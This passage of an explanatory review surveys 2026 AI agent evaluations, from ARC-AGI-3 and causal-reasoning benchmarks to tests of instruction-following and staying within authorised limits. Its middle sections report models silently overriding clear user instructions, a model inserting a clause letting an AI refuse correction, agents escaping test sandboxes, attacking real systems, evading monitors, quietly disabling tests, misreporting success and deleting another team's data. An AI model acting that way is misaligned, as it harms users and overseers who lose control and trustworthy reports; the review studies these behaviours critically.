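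Memory can't explain everything, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with the same two settings, and that was on the easier public games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% compares two different harnesses. On the same harness, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two models released within months of each other.

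It is less clear what changed in the model. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI credits a larger training run and reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), which taught the model to connect information and carry out longer tasks. Astra also retrieves facts from very long texts much better than Sol, which may have helped. None of this shows how much each change contributed, or whether Astra had practised on similar games.

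Such practice is a realistic possibility. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that developers' models had probably trained on material from the two earlier ARC tests, which used static grid puzzles. Gemini 3's written reasoning used those puzzles' colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation kept most ARC-AGI-3 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. Memorised solutions are therefore unlikely to explain the 99.9% result, but a model could still benefit from practice on thousands of generated games in the same format.

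### Notes, tools and the human comparison

Astra takes notes as it plays, which ARC Prize describes as a compact symbolic model of each game. In the public game s5i5, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. Elsewhere it recorded the turn, its position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Earlier models also took notes, but theirs were less precise.

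With a code interpreter, Astra wrote four programs for tu93, a maze with guards. The first found routes, the next two handled combat and moving patrols, and the fourth checked Astra's predictions against what happened on the screen. The spring models rarely did this kind of checking well, and often kept a wrong theory long after the evidence had contradicted it.

A smaller model can do well with similar methods. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The system tests its ideas in short series of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable programs. Running on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition. But because Frieder designed the system for these games, its score partly reflects human preparation.

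According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the test, provided the testers report them along with the cost. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the games. The foundation's early trials support this strictness, since one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

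With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games. The comparison counts only moves and leaves out cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses.

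### From closed games to open-ended work

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted the launch of Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but the ARC Prize foundation uses the term for a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed by the symbolic models that Astra built. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) calls the robustness of these models the key open question and predicts many problems with open-ended tasks.

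The result does show that the best language models can now discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar world by experiment, at least where the world is small and every action has a visible result. In early 2026 it was reasonable to doubt that they could.

Other scores suggest that the skill carries over only partly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of its tests of professional work, which is more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's 18.1% but far below 99.9%. On a broad index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the two models scored almost the same, at 61.2 and 60.9.

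Slow feedback is one likely obstacle. A player who presses a key sees the effect before anything else changes, while a shopkeeper who raises a price may wait a week for the sales figures, and by then the weather and the competition may have changed too. GPT-6 Astra fell far short of the human estimate in the vending-machine simulation, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost money in its real businesses. Those tasks differ from the games in many ways, so the delay may not be the cause, but the results do show that a near-perfect score in the games doesn't guarantee competence in a slower environment.

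ARC-AGI-3 provides almost no evidence about how models handle conflicting goals, because each game has one way to win and the level ends when the agent wins. The manager of an emergency room wants short waits, fair treatment and low costs, and no signal appears when an agent has found the right balance. An agent could learn every rule of the hospital and still misjudge how the manager would trade these goals off against each other.

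Mistakes in the games also do little harm. Players can learn what a key does by pressing it, and a wrong press usually just uses up a move. Some games have an undo action, and human testers could restart a level at any time. In a payroll system, pressing an unknown button could send out the wrong salaries. A good agent there would read the documentation or ask somebody first, and ARC-AGI-3 rewards neither. The evidence applies best where a user can give the agent a test copy of the system that shows results quickly and can be reset. Even then, somebody has to check that the agent has learned the right rule, because the case that would expose a wrong one may not come up in the test copy.

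## Doing what was asked and no more

The ARC-AGI-3 games hide the goal and let the player do anything the keys allow. At work, a user usually states the request and also expects the agent to respect limits, many of them unstated. Suppose a manager asks an agent to remove duplicate records from a customer database, and some real customers go missing. The agent may have misunderstood and treated two people with the same name as one. It may have understood but decided to remove inactive customers as well. Or it may have deleted records in another department's files without permission. The manager sees the same damage in each case, but clearer wording would prevent only the misunderstanding.

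A model represents a goal correctly if it can state what the user wants and apply that to new cases. It follows the goal if it acts on it even when another course looks easier or better. The stock-trading models that named the right goal but kept the wrong stocks represented the goal but did not follow it in all their trades. To detect this gap, researchers need evidence of what the model understood as well as a record of what it did.

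### Unclear requests

*SynthDCB* (2026), a test of agents that control devices, gave nine models the same tasks in eight styles of wording. When the instructions left details implicit, the success rate of OpenAI's Astra was 36.3 percentage points lower than with the standard template. Its accuracy on individual device settings fell by only 22.8 points, so it often got part of the request right. Some of the drop comes from missing information rather than misunderstanding. No reader can reliably recover a detail that the user left out, so the right response is often to ask for it.

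*DelegationBench* (2026) tests when agents ask before acting. It uses matched pairs of scenarios to check whether a model acts more or less often when the circumstances change. In a separate check, three models received a written policy that determined the correct decision. This helps distinguish an agent that cannot follow a rule from one that judges badly without one.

An agent can also produce the right result in a way the user ruled out. In *MultiVerse* (2026), 30.6% of failed attempts passed every check on the outcome and the final answer but broke an instruction, such as one to avoid redundant tool calls. The designers added such instructions to make the tasks harder, so the share in ordinary work may differ.

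### Silent changes to business instructions

*I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 business prompts each, for a total of 2,175 evaluations. The prompts were clear and lawful work orders, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or writing a personnel policy. A model was supposed to write what the user requested or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. A silent override was a draft in which the model weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user.

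For example, suppose two companies have agreed that payment is due in 15 days, and a user asks a model to write the clause. The model does what was asked if it writes 15 days, even if it recommends 30 in a note below the clause. Writing 30 days into the clause, or adding a grace period nobody agreed to, is a silent override, and the user may sign the contract without noticing.

Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode the instruction in 42.8% of prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The pooled rate for the other thirteen models was 5.8%, and the highest among them was 13.8%, for Gemini 4 Neon. Excluding prompts that produced no complete result raises the Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%.

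The gap was especially wide in law, human resources, healthcare and finance. In law, the two Claude models together had a rate of 70.8%, against 19.9% for the others. In human resources, the rates were 66.7% and 5.1%. Cautious wording is often appropriate in these fields, so the Claude models may have used it even in drafts where the user had already made the decision. Misreading is a less likely explanation, because Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available and would have had to misread clear instructions about six times as often as the rest. This argument is indirect, though, because a draft alone doesn't show what the model understood. The rates also depend on where the judge draws the line between a weakened instruction and a harmless drafting choice.

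AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells language models and agents to businesses and competes with Anthropic for customers. That is a good reason for someone without a stake to repeat the test, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

AlShikh also challenged the Claude models on 65 of the overrides, over four turns each. The model admitted in 75.4% of these cases that it had substituted its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weak evidence of why it made the change, because a model composes its explanation from the transcript and usually has no record of the computation that produced the draft. Repeated accusations also make a confession more likely, whether the change came from judgement, a misreading or habit. A tester could measure this effect by challenging the model in the same way on drafts that had followed the instruction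 and counting the false confessions.

*Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) describes one such explanation. Lundqvist asked Opus 5.5 to help write training documents that would make an AI's willingness to accept correction believable "even in extreme cases". The model added a clause that allowed an AI to decline changes it found abhorrent, which undermined the experiment. When Lundqvist pressed it, Opus 5.5 wrote that neither its notes nor the transcript recorded a reason, then offered a "most likely" one, guessing about its own earlier output much as an outside reader would.

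### Noticing without acting

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than a later confession, though it may still be incomplete. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes models that were told to summarise documents and report only what they stated. In one case, a model identified the document as fabricated propaganda in its reasoning, then wrote a summary that departed completely from the text. Two other summaries stated the opposite of the source's claim, with no disclaimer. The paper concludes that the models understood the instruction and overrode it. The written reasoning supports this for the cases shown, but individual cases don't establish how common the behaviour is.

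Agents can also notice a problem, report it and carry on. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which an outdated instruction file asked for one coding convention while the existing code used another. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each had to add a feature. In 79 of its 80 runs, Claude Code warned of the conflict but obeyed the outdated file. It was still following instructions, since the file was itself an instruction and the user could read the warning. Codex CLI went further in 20 of its 80 runs by rewriting existing code to match the file, and the project's own tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

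Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions to say that the existing code took precedence. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped. The agents could evidently follow the code all along but lacked a rule about which source to prioritize.

Strict obedience isn't always right either. In its simulations of agents at work, Anthropic counts it as a failure when a model carries out a harmful request or pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude reported apparent wrongdoing to a company's leadership. A simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reviewed the evidence and rejected the concerns. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up. The lead researcher, Aengus Lynch, called this "clearly an example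 of AI out of control", even if the motives were ethical. Payment terms that two companies have lawfully agreed on raise no comparable dilemma, and a model that disagrees with them can add a note.

### Staying within the authorised target

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond what it is authorised to do when its task is very difficult or impossible.

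In the test described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model has to break into a simulated target and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI chose the hardest such problems and planted a second flag outside the assigned target, in the software that surrounds the test. A model fails if it mounts a substantial attack on that software. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to released products, did so 48% of the time according to the launch announcement, and 55.4% of the time at maximum reasoning effort according to the system card. GPT-6 Astra never did. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of attempts and left it unsolved in the rest.

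The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Sol on cybersecurity tasks. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of those runs, so the 48% is not a general rate of misconduct. The rates for the other four models in that study ranged from 7.8% to 14.1%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit it when asked, so confessions are unreliable in both directions.

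OpenAI's test can't fully distinguish a model that failed to infer a limit from one that inferred it and ignored it. OpenAI expected a well-aligned model to know, without a specific rule, that the surrounding software was off limits. Astra's result of zero shows that it stayed within bounds, which is what a user needs, but doesn't show why. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, though it says it built no training environments to target this test. It also warns that the test covers only two planted services.

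OpenAI ran other tests in which the model had already met an explicit barrier, so failures are harder to explain by the model not knowing the limit. In one, the agent had just received a warning or been denied access. Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another, a second model had blocked an action and told the agent not to try anything similar. Sol tried to get past the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra in none. Astra's 19% came mostly from low-stakes situations, but it shows that a perfect score on one kind of limit doesn't guarantee a perfect score on the others.

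A test of simulated office work shows how much difference a stated rule can make. The researchers counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, first without and then with a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

More than half of Sol's bad outcomes disappeared once it had the policy, so many of them probably came from a missing or unclear rule. Astra gained little, either because it already followed most of the policy or because its remaining errors had other causes. Results from *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), a test of teams of coding agents, also favour explicit limits. No run edited a secrets file that the instructions named. The newest models failed to change exactly the right files 34 times, each time because they left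 required files unchanged rather than because they edited extra ones.

All these results may partly reflect models behaving better when they recognise a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which weakens one of the main sources of evidence about what a model understood before it acted.

### Cheating on ordinary tasks

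In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

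Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Grok 4.7 at 50.9%. Gray Swan is not fully independent of OpenAI, because it has worked with the company, including on tests for the GPT-6 Astra system card. However, it also publishes results for OpenAI's competitors using the same measure.

A comparison with AlShikh's results suggests that restraint and faithful drafting are separate qualities:

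| Model | Silently changed the instruction | Cheated on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% | 1.1% |

Opus 5.5 cheated about half as often as Gemini 4 Neon but overrode instructions about three times as often, so a company that chose a model by its cheating rate alone could still get contracts that differ from what its staff requested. The cheating rate also combines different causes. Gray Swan's score counts the deletion of the shared file whether the agent didn't know that another team needed it or knew and deleted it anyway to free up space.

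### Incidents on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

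An agent that works around a restriction has probably registered it in some form, but may have treated it as a technical fault. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the agent knew that somebody wanted it to stop.

Anthropic came closer to answering that question in its analysis of earlier incidents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Several then attacked real systems as part of their cybersecurity exercises. To check whether the false information explained the attacks, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions.

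The false belief therefore can't be the whole explanation in that case. But acknowledging a possibility is weaker than being sure, and a single transcript can't show how often this happens. Anthropic found that the models had kept to their assigned exercises throughout and had sometimes tried to stop. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out an attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software it has since added that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Such software can work whether the agent misunderstood its limits or ignored them.

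Lists of incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because people rarely report an agent that did as it was told. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports. An AI classifier labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness and rated 3.4% as severe.

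*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports rates from 8,600 real coding sessions. Agents evaded a monitor in severe ways in around 2% of sessions, and severely misrepresented their success in around 2%. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation. Others reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them, which is strong evidence that the model represented the limit but did not follow it. At a 2% rate, a team that runs 100 sessions a day should expect about two false reports of success daily, and it could not identify them from the agents' reports alone.

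## Answering causal questions posed in words

An agent that stays within its limits can still do harm if it misjudges the effects of its actions. A player in the ARC-AGI-3 games could learn what an action did by pressing a key, but an agent that recommends a supplier or a medical treatment usually has only a description and some figures from which to predict the effect before anyone acts. Most tests of this ability use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual.

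### Choosing a kidney-stone treatment

A well-known set of medical data shows how the levels differ. Doctors gave 350 kidney-stone patients treatment A and another 350 treatment B:

| | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Association is about which things occur together. Of the patients who received B, 83% recovered, compared with 78% of those who received A. This describes these patients correctly, but it is a poor guide to which treatment to choose.

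Choosing between the treatments requires predicting the effect of an intervention, that is, how many patients would recover if the hospital gave everyone A or gave everyone B. Treatment A has the higher cure rate for both small and large stones. It looks worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to cure. Stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the chance of recovery, so it is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

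The adjustment formula removes the distortion:

P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

The left side is the probability of outcome y if somebody sets the treatment to x, and "do" marks the intervention. The right side takes the cure rate for treatment x within each group z and weights it by that group's share of all patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones:

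A: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

After adjustment for stone size, A is better than B, at about 83% to 78%. This answer is right only if stone size is the only confounder. The table can't confirm that, so somebody has to know how the doctors chose between the treatments.

A counterfactual question concerns a particular case, such as whether A would have cured a patient with a small stone who received B and did not recover. Among patients with small stones, B fails for about 13 in 100 and A for about 7. If those 7 are all among the 13, A would have cured the other 6, or slightly under half of the patients for whom B failed. If the two groups don't overlap, A would have cured all 13. The table can't show which is true, because no patient received both treatments.

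### Two tests built from causal graphs

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released two tests of these skills in 2023, CLadder and Corr2Cause. Both start from causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. CLadder consists of yes-or-no questions, about 10,000 of them across Pearl's three levels according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). A program computes each answer from the graph and its probabilities, and templates turn the problem into words, as *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains.

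*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in this format. In an imaginary world, a husband affects his wife and an alarm clock, and the wife also affects the clock. There is a 77% chance that the husband sets the alarm. The clock has a 76% chance of ringing if he sets it and a 26% chance if he doesn't. The question is whether the clock is more likely to ring than to stay silent. The total probability that it rings is 0.76 × 0.77 + 0.26 × 0.23 = 0.645, so the answer is yes.

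That question is about association. A question about intervention would ask whether setting the alarm makes the clock more likely to ring. Nothing in this world affects both the husband and the clock, so a solver can answer it by comparing 76% with 26%. If the graph contained a confounder, the solver would need the adjustment formula.

Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, works in the opposite direction. Each problem lists correlations, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows from them. For example, suppose a closed system has three variables, and A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. It follows that A directly causes C. If C caused A or B, then A and B would correlate with each other, so the only remaining possibility is that both of them cause C.

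Suppose A and B correlate but become independent once C is held fixed. Three causal graphs fit these facts: A causes C, which causes B; B causes C, which causes A; or C causes both. Corr2Cause counts a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits, so the claim that A causes C is invalid because it holds only in the first.

Language models did badly at first. Only about 15% of the test's claims were valid, so a model could reach 85% accuracy by rejecting every claim. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of valid claims that a model finds with the share of its "valid" answers that are correct. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, and the best of 17 models, the much smaller BART MNLI, scored 33.4. GPT-3 Curie, an older model, scored 26.4 by calling every claim valid, so GPT-4 did little better than a model with no skill. On CLadder, where guessing gives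 50% accuracy, Clarke, Karn and colleagues later measured 55.5% for GPT-3.5 and 71.0% for GPT-4 (*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, 2026).

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through the steps of a standard algorithm, one question at a time, and all five improved on Corr2Cause. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on the task than conventional ones. Both studies predate the current models.

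### The "causal parrots" dispute

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models cannot be causal and merely recite causal facts from their training text. They conjecture that the models' correct causal answers come from statistical patterns in sentences about causes. For example, a model can learn that questions about smoking and cancer go with the answer "yes" without any data on smokers. The paper's experiments suggested that the models of the time were weak even at reciting causal facts.

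Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reached a more favourable view the same year, reporting strong results and evidence that language models have useful causal knowledge. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) note in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that GPT models outperformed earlier methods on counterfactual questions in that study. They add that the questions were simple, typically giving one premise and asking what would have happened without it.

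Both sides can be partly right, because recalled knowledge is often what a causal analysis lacks. The adjustment formula doesn't specify which variable a hospital should adjust for. A model that has read that doctors tend to reserve one treatment for large stones can identify stone size as that variable, which is useful to the hospital even if the model only recalled it. Recall becomes a problem when the case is new or differs from the usual one, for example if this hospital assigned treatments by lottery.

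To tell recalled answers from derived ones, researchers can invent variables, reverse familiar relations or add a counterfactual premise. Jin and colleagues trained several models on Corr2Cause questions, and the best, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, reached an F1 score of 94.7. Its score fell to 67.9 when they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so that A became Z and B became Y, and to 55.5 when they reworded the claims. GPT2-Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0 on the renamed questions. Neither change altered the logic, so much of what these small models had learned concerned the letters and phrases. The gains that Sgouritsa and colleagues obtained with step-by-step questions, however, persisted after the variables were renamed.

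A much newer model, GPT-5.5, passed similar checks on CLadder. Clarke and colleagues found that, with reasoning turned on, it scored 94.7% on newly generated questions, 94.1% when nonsense words replaced the familiar variables, and 95.2% when the causal relations contradicted common sense. Recalled facts about the world can't explain these results, since they wouldn't help with nonsense words and would often mislead when the relations contradict common sense. But a model can also raise its score by learning patterns in how the program writes the questions.

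### Shortcuts in CLadder

Clarke and colleagues argue that this is the most likely reason for the high scores. They found that comparing the first two probabilities in the text is enough to answer many questions about the effect of an intervention, even when the text contains up to seven. They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of a question, the order of its probabilities and the presence of words like "increase". The classifier scored 86.8% without representing the causal graph.

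The table compares it with language models on all questions and on three types of question. Collider questions involve two causes of a common effect. For example, if either of two illnesses can put a person in hospital, the illnesses may be correlated among hospital patients although neither causes the other. The counterfactual questions here describe worlds where fixed rules determine every outcome.

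| Solver | All questions | Effect of an intervention | Collider | Counterfactual without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 96.8% | 100.0% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 98.5% | 62.5% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 96.2% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 99.6% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 99.1% | 69.7% | 93.4% |

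The results in two columns are evidence against a simple shortcut explanation. On the counterfactual questions, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both reasoning models scored above 93%. The reasoning models were therefore not relying on the surface features that Clarke and colleagues gave the random forest. The collider questions contain the easiest pattern, because the correct answer depends only on whether the question asks if one variable affects the other or if it does not. A model that had learned the program's patterns should have found this one, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 69.7% with reasoning.

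Clarke and colleagues also deleted information that a solver should need. Removing the background conditions, the causal graph or both lowered five leading models' scores by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without the graph, a solver can't know whether to adjust for a confounder, so this is good evidence that the questions rarely test adjustment. With some or all of the probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Some graphs determine the answer without any numbers, and common sense suggests the right answer to many of the ordinary stories, so Clarke and colleagues were too strict in expecting scores to fall to 50%.

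Small changes to a question could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly in all 100 runs. After the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it was wrong nearly every time. It answered an almost identical question correctly in only 8% of runs. This is strong evidence that the model is unreliable on those questions, whatever method it used to answer them.

Results conflict on a second benchmark, CounterBench, which uses abstract variable names. Clarke and colleagues measured 50.3% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning and concluded that skill on CLadder does not carry over. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, report 83.6% for GPT-5.5. Clarke and colleagues required one-word answers, which may be part of the reason, but neither paper explains the gap. In Clarke and colleagues' results, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored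 within about two points of chance. A fault in the setup could produce that pattern as easily as a shared inability.

Past exposure to CLadder is still a concern because copies of it are all over the internet. Clarke and colleagues trained four open models that had probably never seen it, and 2,000 examples raised each model's score from between 52% and 64% to above 80%. They raise the same objection to *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026), which reports that training on causal problems carried over to CLadder and other tests but does not check for shortcuts. The current scores show that reasoning models can answer textbook questions of this kind, but they are weaker evidence that the models would notice a confounder in an unfamiliar report.

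### One passage, three questions

*METER* tests all three levels on the same text, so differences between passages can't explain differences between levels. It contains 4,145 passages, mostly from news and Wikipedia, each with three multiple-choice questions. The first asks for a cause or effect that the passage describes, the second asks what a new action would lead to, and the third asks what would have happened if a past event had been different. To make it harder for models to answer from memory, Li and colleagues kept only pairs of events that three language models judged causally unrelated without seeing the passage.

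| Solver | Cause or effect in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The human figures come from five students who each answered questions on 100 passages. The models also made different kinds of mistakes at different levels. When Gemini 3 Flash got the first question wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. On the counterfactual questions, about half of its wrong answers were statements the passage did not support.

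An experiment on a small model, Qwen3-4B, suggests one reason. Li and colleagues blocked information from flowing from the relevant sentences to the answer options in the first 24 layers. Accuracy on the first question fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, but accuracy on the harder intervention question stayed at about 53%, so the model had apparently made little use of those sentences when answering it. Larger commercial models may work differently, and their developers do not release the weights needed for such an experiment.

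The levels are harder to compare than they seem, because the first question is closer to reading comprehension than to association in Pearl's sense. The passage states or implies its answer, while the other two questions require a prediction. Some of the predictions are also debatable. A sample passage says that Aimery of Cyprus may have taken the title of king in April or May 1196, because the Pope called him king in a letter that December. The answer key gives the letter as the reason he took the title, but a letter in December can't cause an event in the spring. In the passage, "because" introduces the historian's evidence for the date.

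The intervention question for the same passage is what would happen if the Pope made the new Catholic bishops share their income with the Greek Orthodox bishops. The answer marked correct is that the Catholics would use the payments to pressure the Greeks into accepting their authority, which the passage neither states nor implies. One bad passage doesn't show how common such errors are, and the students' 91% suggests that most answer keys are at least predictable. Still, the models' decline could be partly due to the keyed answers becoming less certain at the higher levels.

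### Changing a premise and changing it back

Double counterfactual consistency checks a model's answers without an answer key. In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model answer a question, change one premise and answer again, then undo the change and answer a third time. The first and third answers should match.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions. A quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's model Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added to the problem a promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, and calculated that 20 were OLED. After it removed the promotion, it got 25 again and passed.

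Phi-4 failed to undo a change it had made to a word problem about toys. A child has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and some balls, 62 toys in all, so there are 14 balls. The model raised the total to 70 and correctly got 22 balls. To undo the change, it restored the total to 62 but also reduced the stuffed animals from 8 to 6, then correctly calculated 16 balls from the wrong numbers. Failing to restore the original state would also matter for an agent asked to reverse a change in a database.

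Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were accurate more often than they were consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorised answers. On CruxEval, which asks about short computer programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Repeating the procedure until the first and third answers matched improved accuracy on most mathematics problems with an added condition, but results on altered programs were mixed.

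A match is weaker evidence of causal reasoning than the researchers suggest. The third question repeats the first, so a model can answer it correctly even if its second answer was wrong. The model can also see its first answer and copy it. Lin and colleagues saw this happen after they deliberately overtrained a model by rewarding matching answers. The model reasoned its way to one conclusion but then repeated its original answer. They suggest running the three steps separately when copying is a concern. The problems mostly require arithmetic under a changed premise, with no confounder to find. The method is most useful for catching a model that loses track of what it changed. The published results do not cover any leading model from 2026.

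### Open what-if questions

Many practical questions have no single correct answer. *The Illusion of What If* collects 220 of them, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. Six models wrote free-form answers, and GPT-5.4 graded each answer in two ways. It split the answer into claims and checked whether the text supported each causal link between them. It also scored the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two grades.

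GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. GLM-5.1 scored lowest, with 52.0. Wang and colleagues also examined the weak answers, those that scored below 60. Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common fault for every model, affecting 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60–70% of the other models'. GPT-5.5 departed from the premise in 14.5% of its weak answers, while the others did so in 30–39%.

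The grader does not appear to have favoured models from its own family, since Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the six models in the same order. The scores also agreed fairly well with human judgements. But the check on causal links measures only whether the answer states them clearly, so an answer can pass with a false mechanism or fail for skipping an obvious step. Wang and colleagues do not report scores for answers written by people, so it is hard to know whether 64.6 is poor. A historian's short answer about a world without smartphones would have gaps too. The results support the modest conclusion that even strong models often leave out steps, which makes their forecasts harder to check.

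### Data that come without a graph

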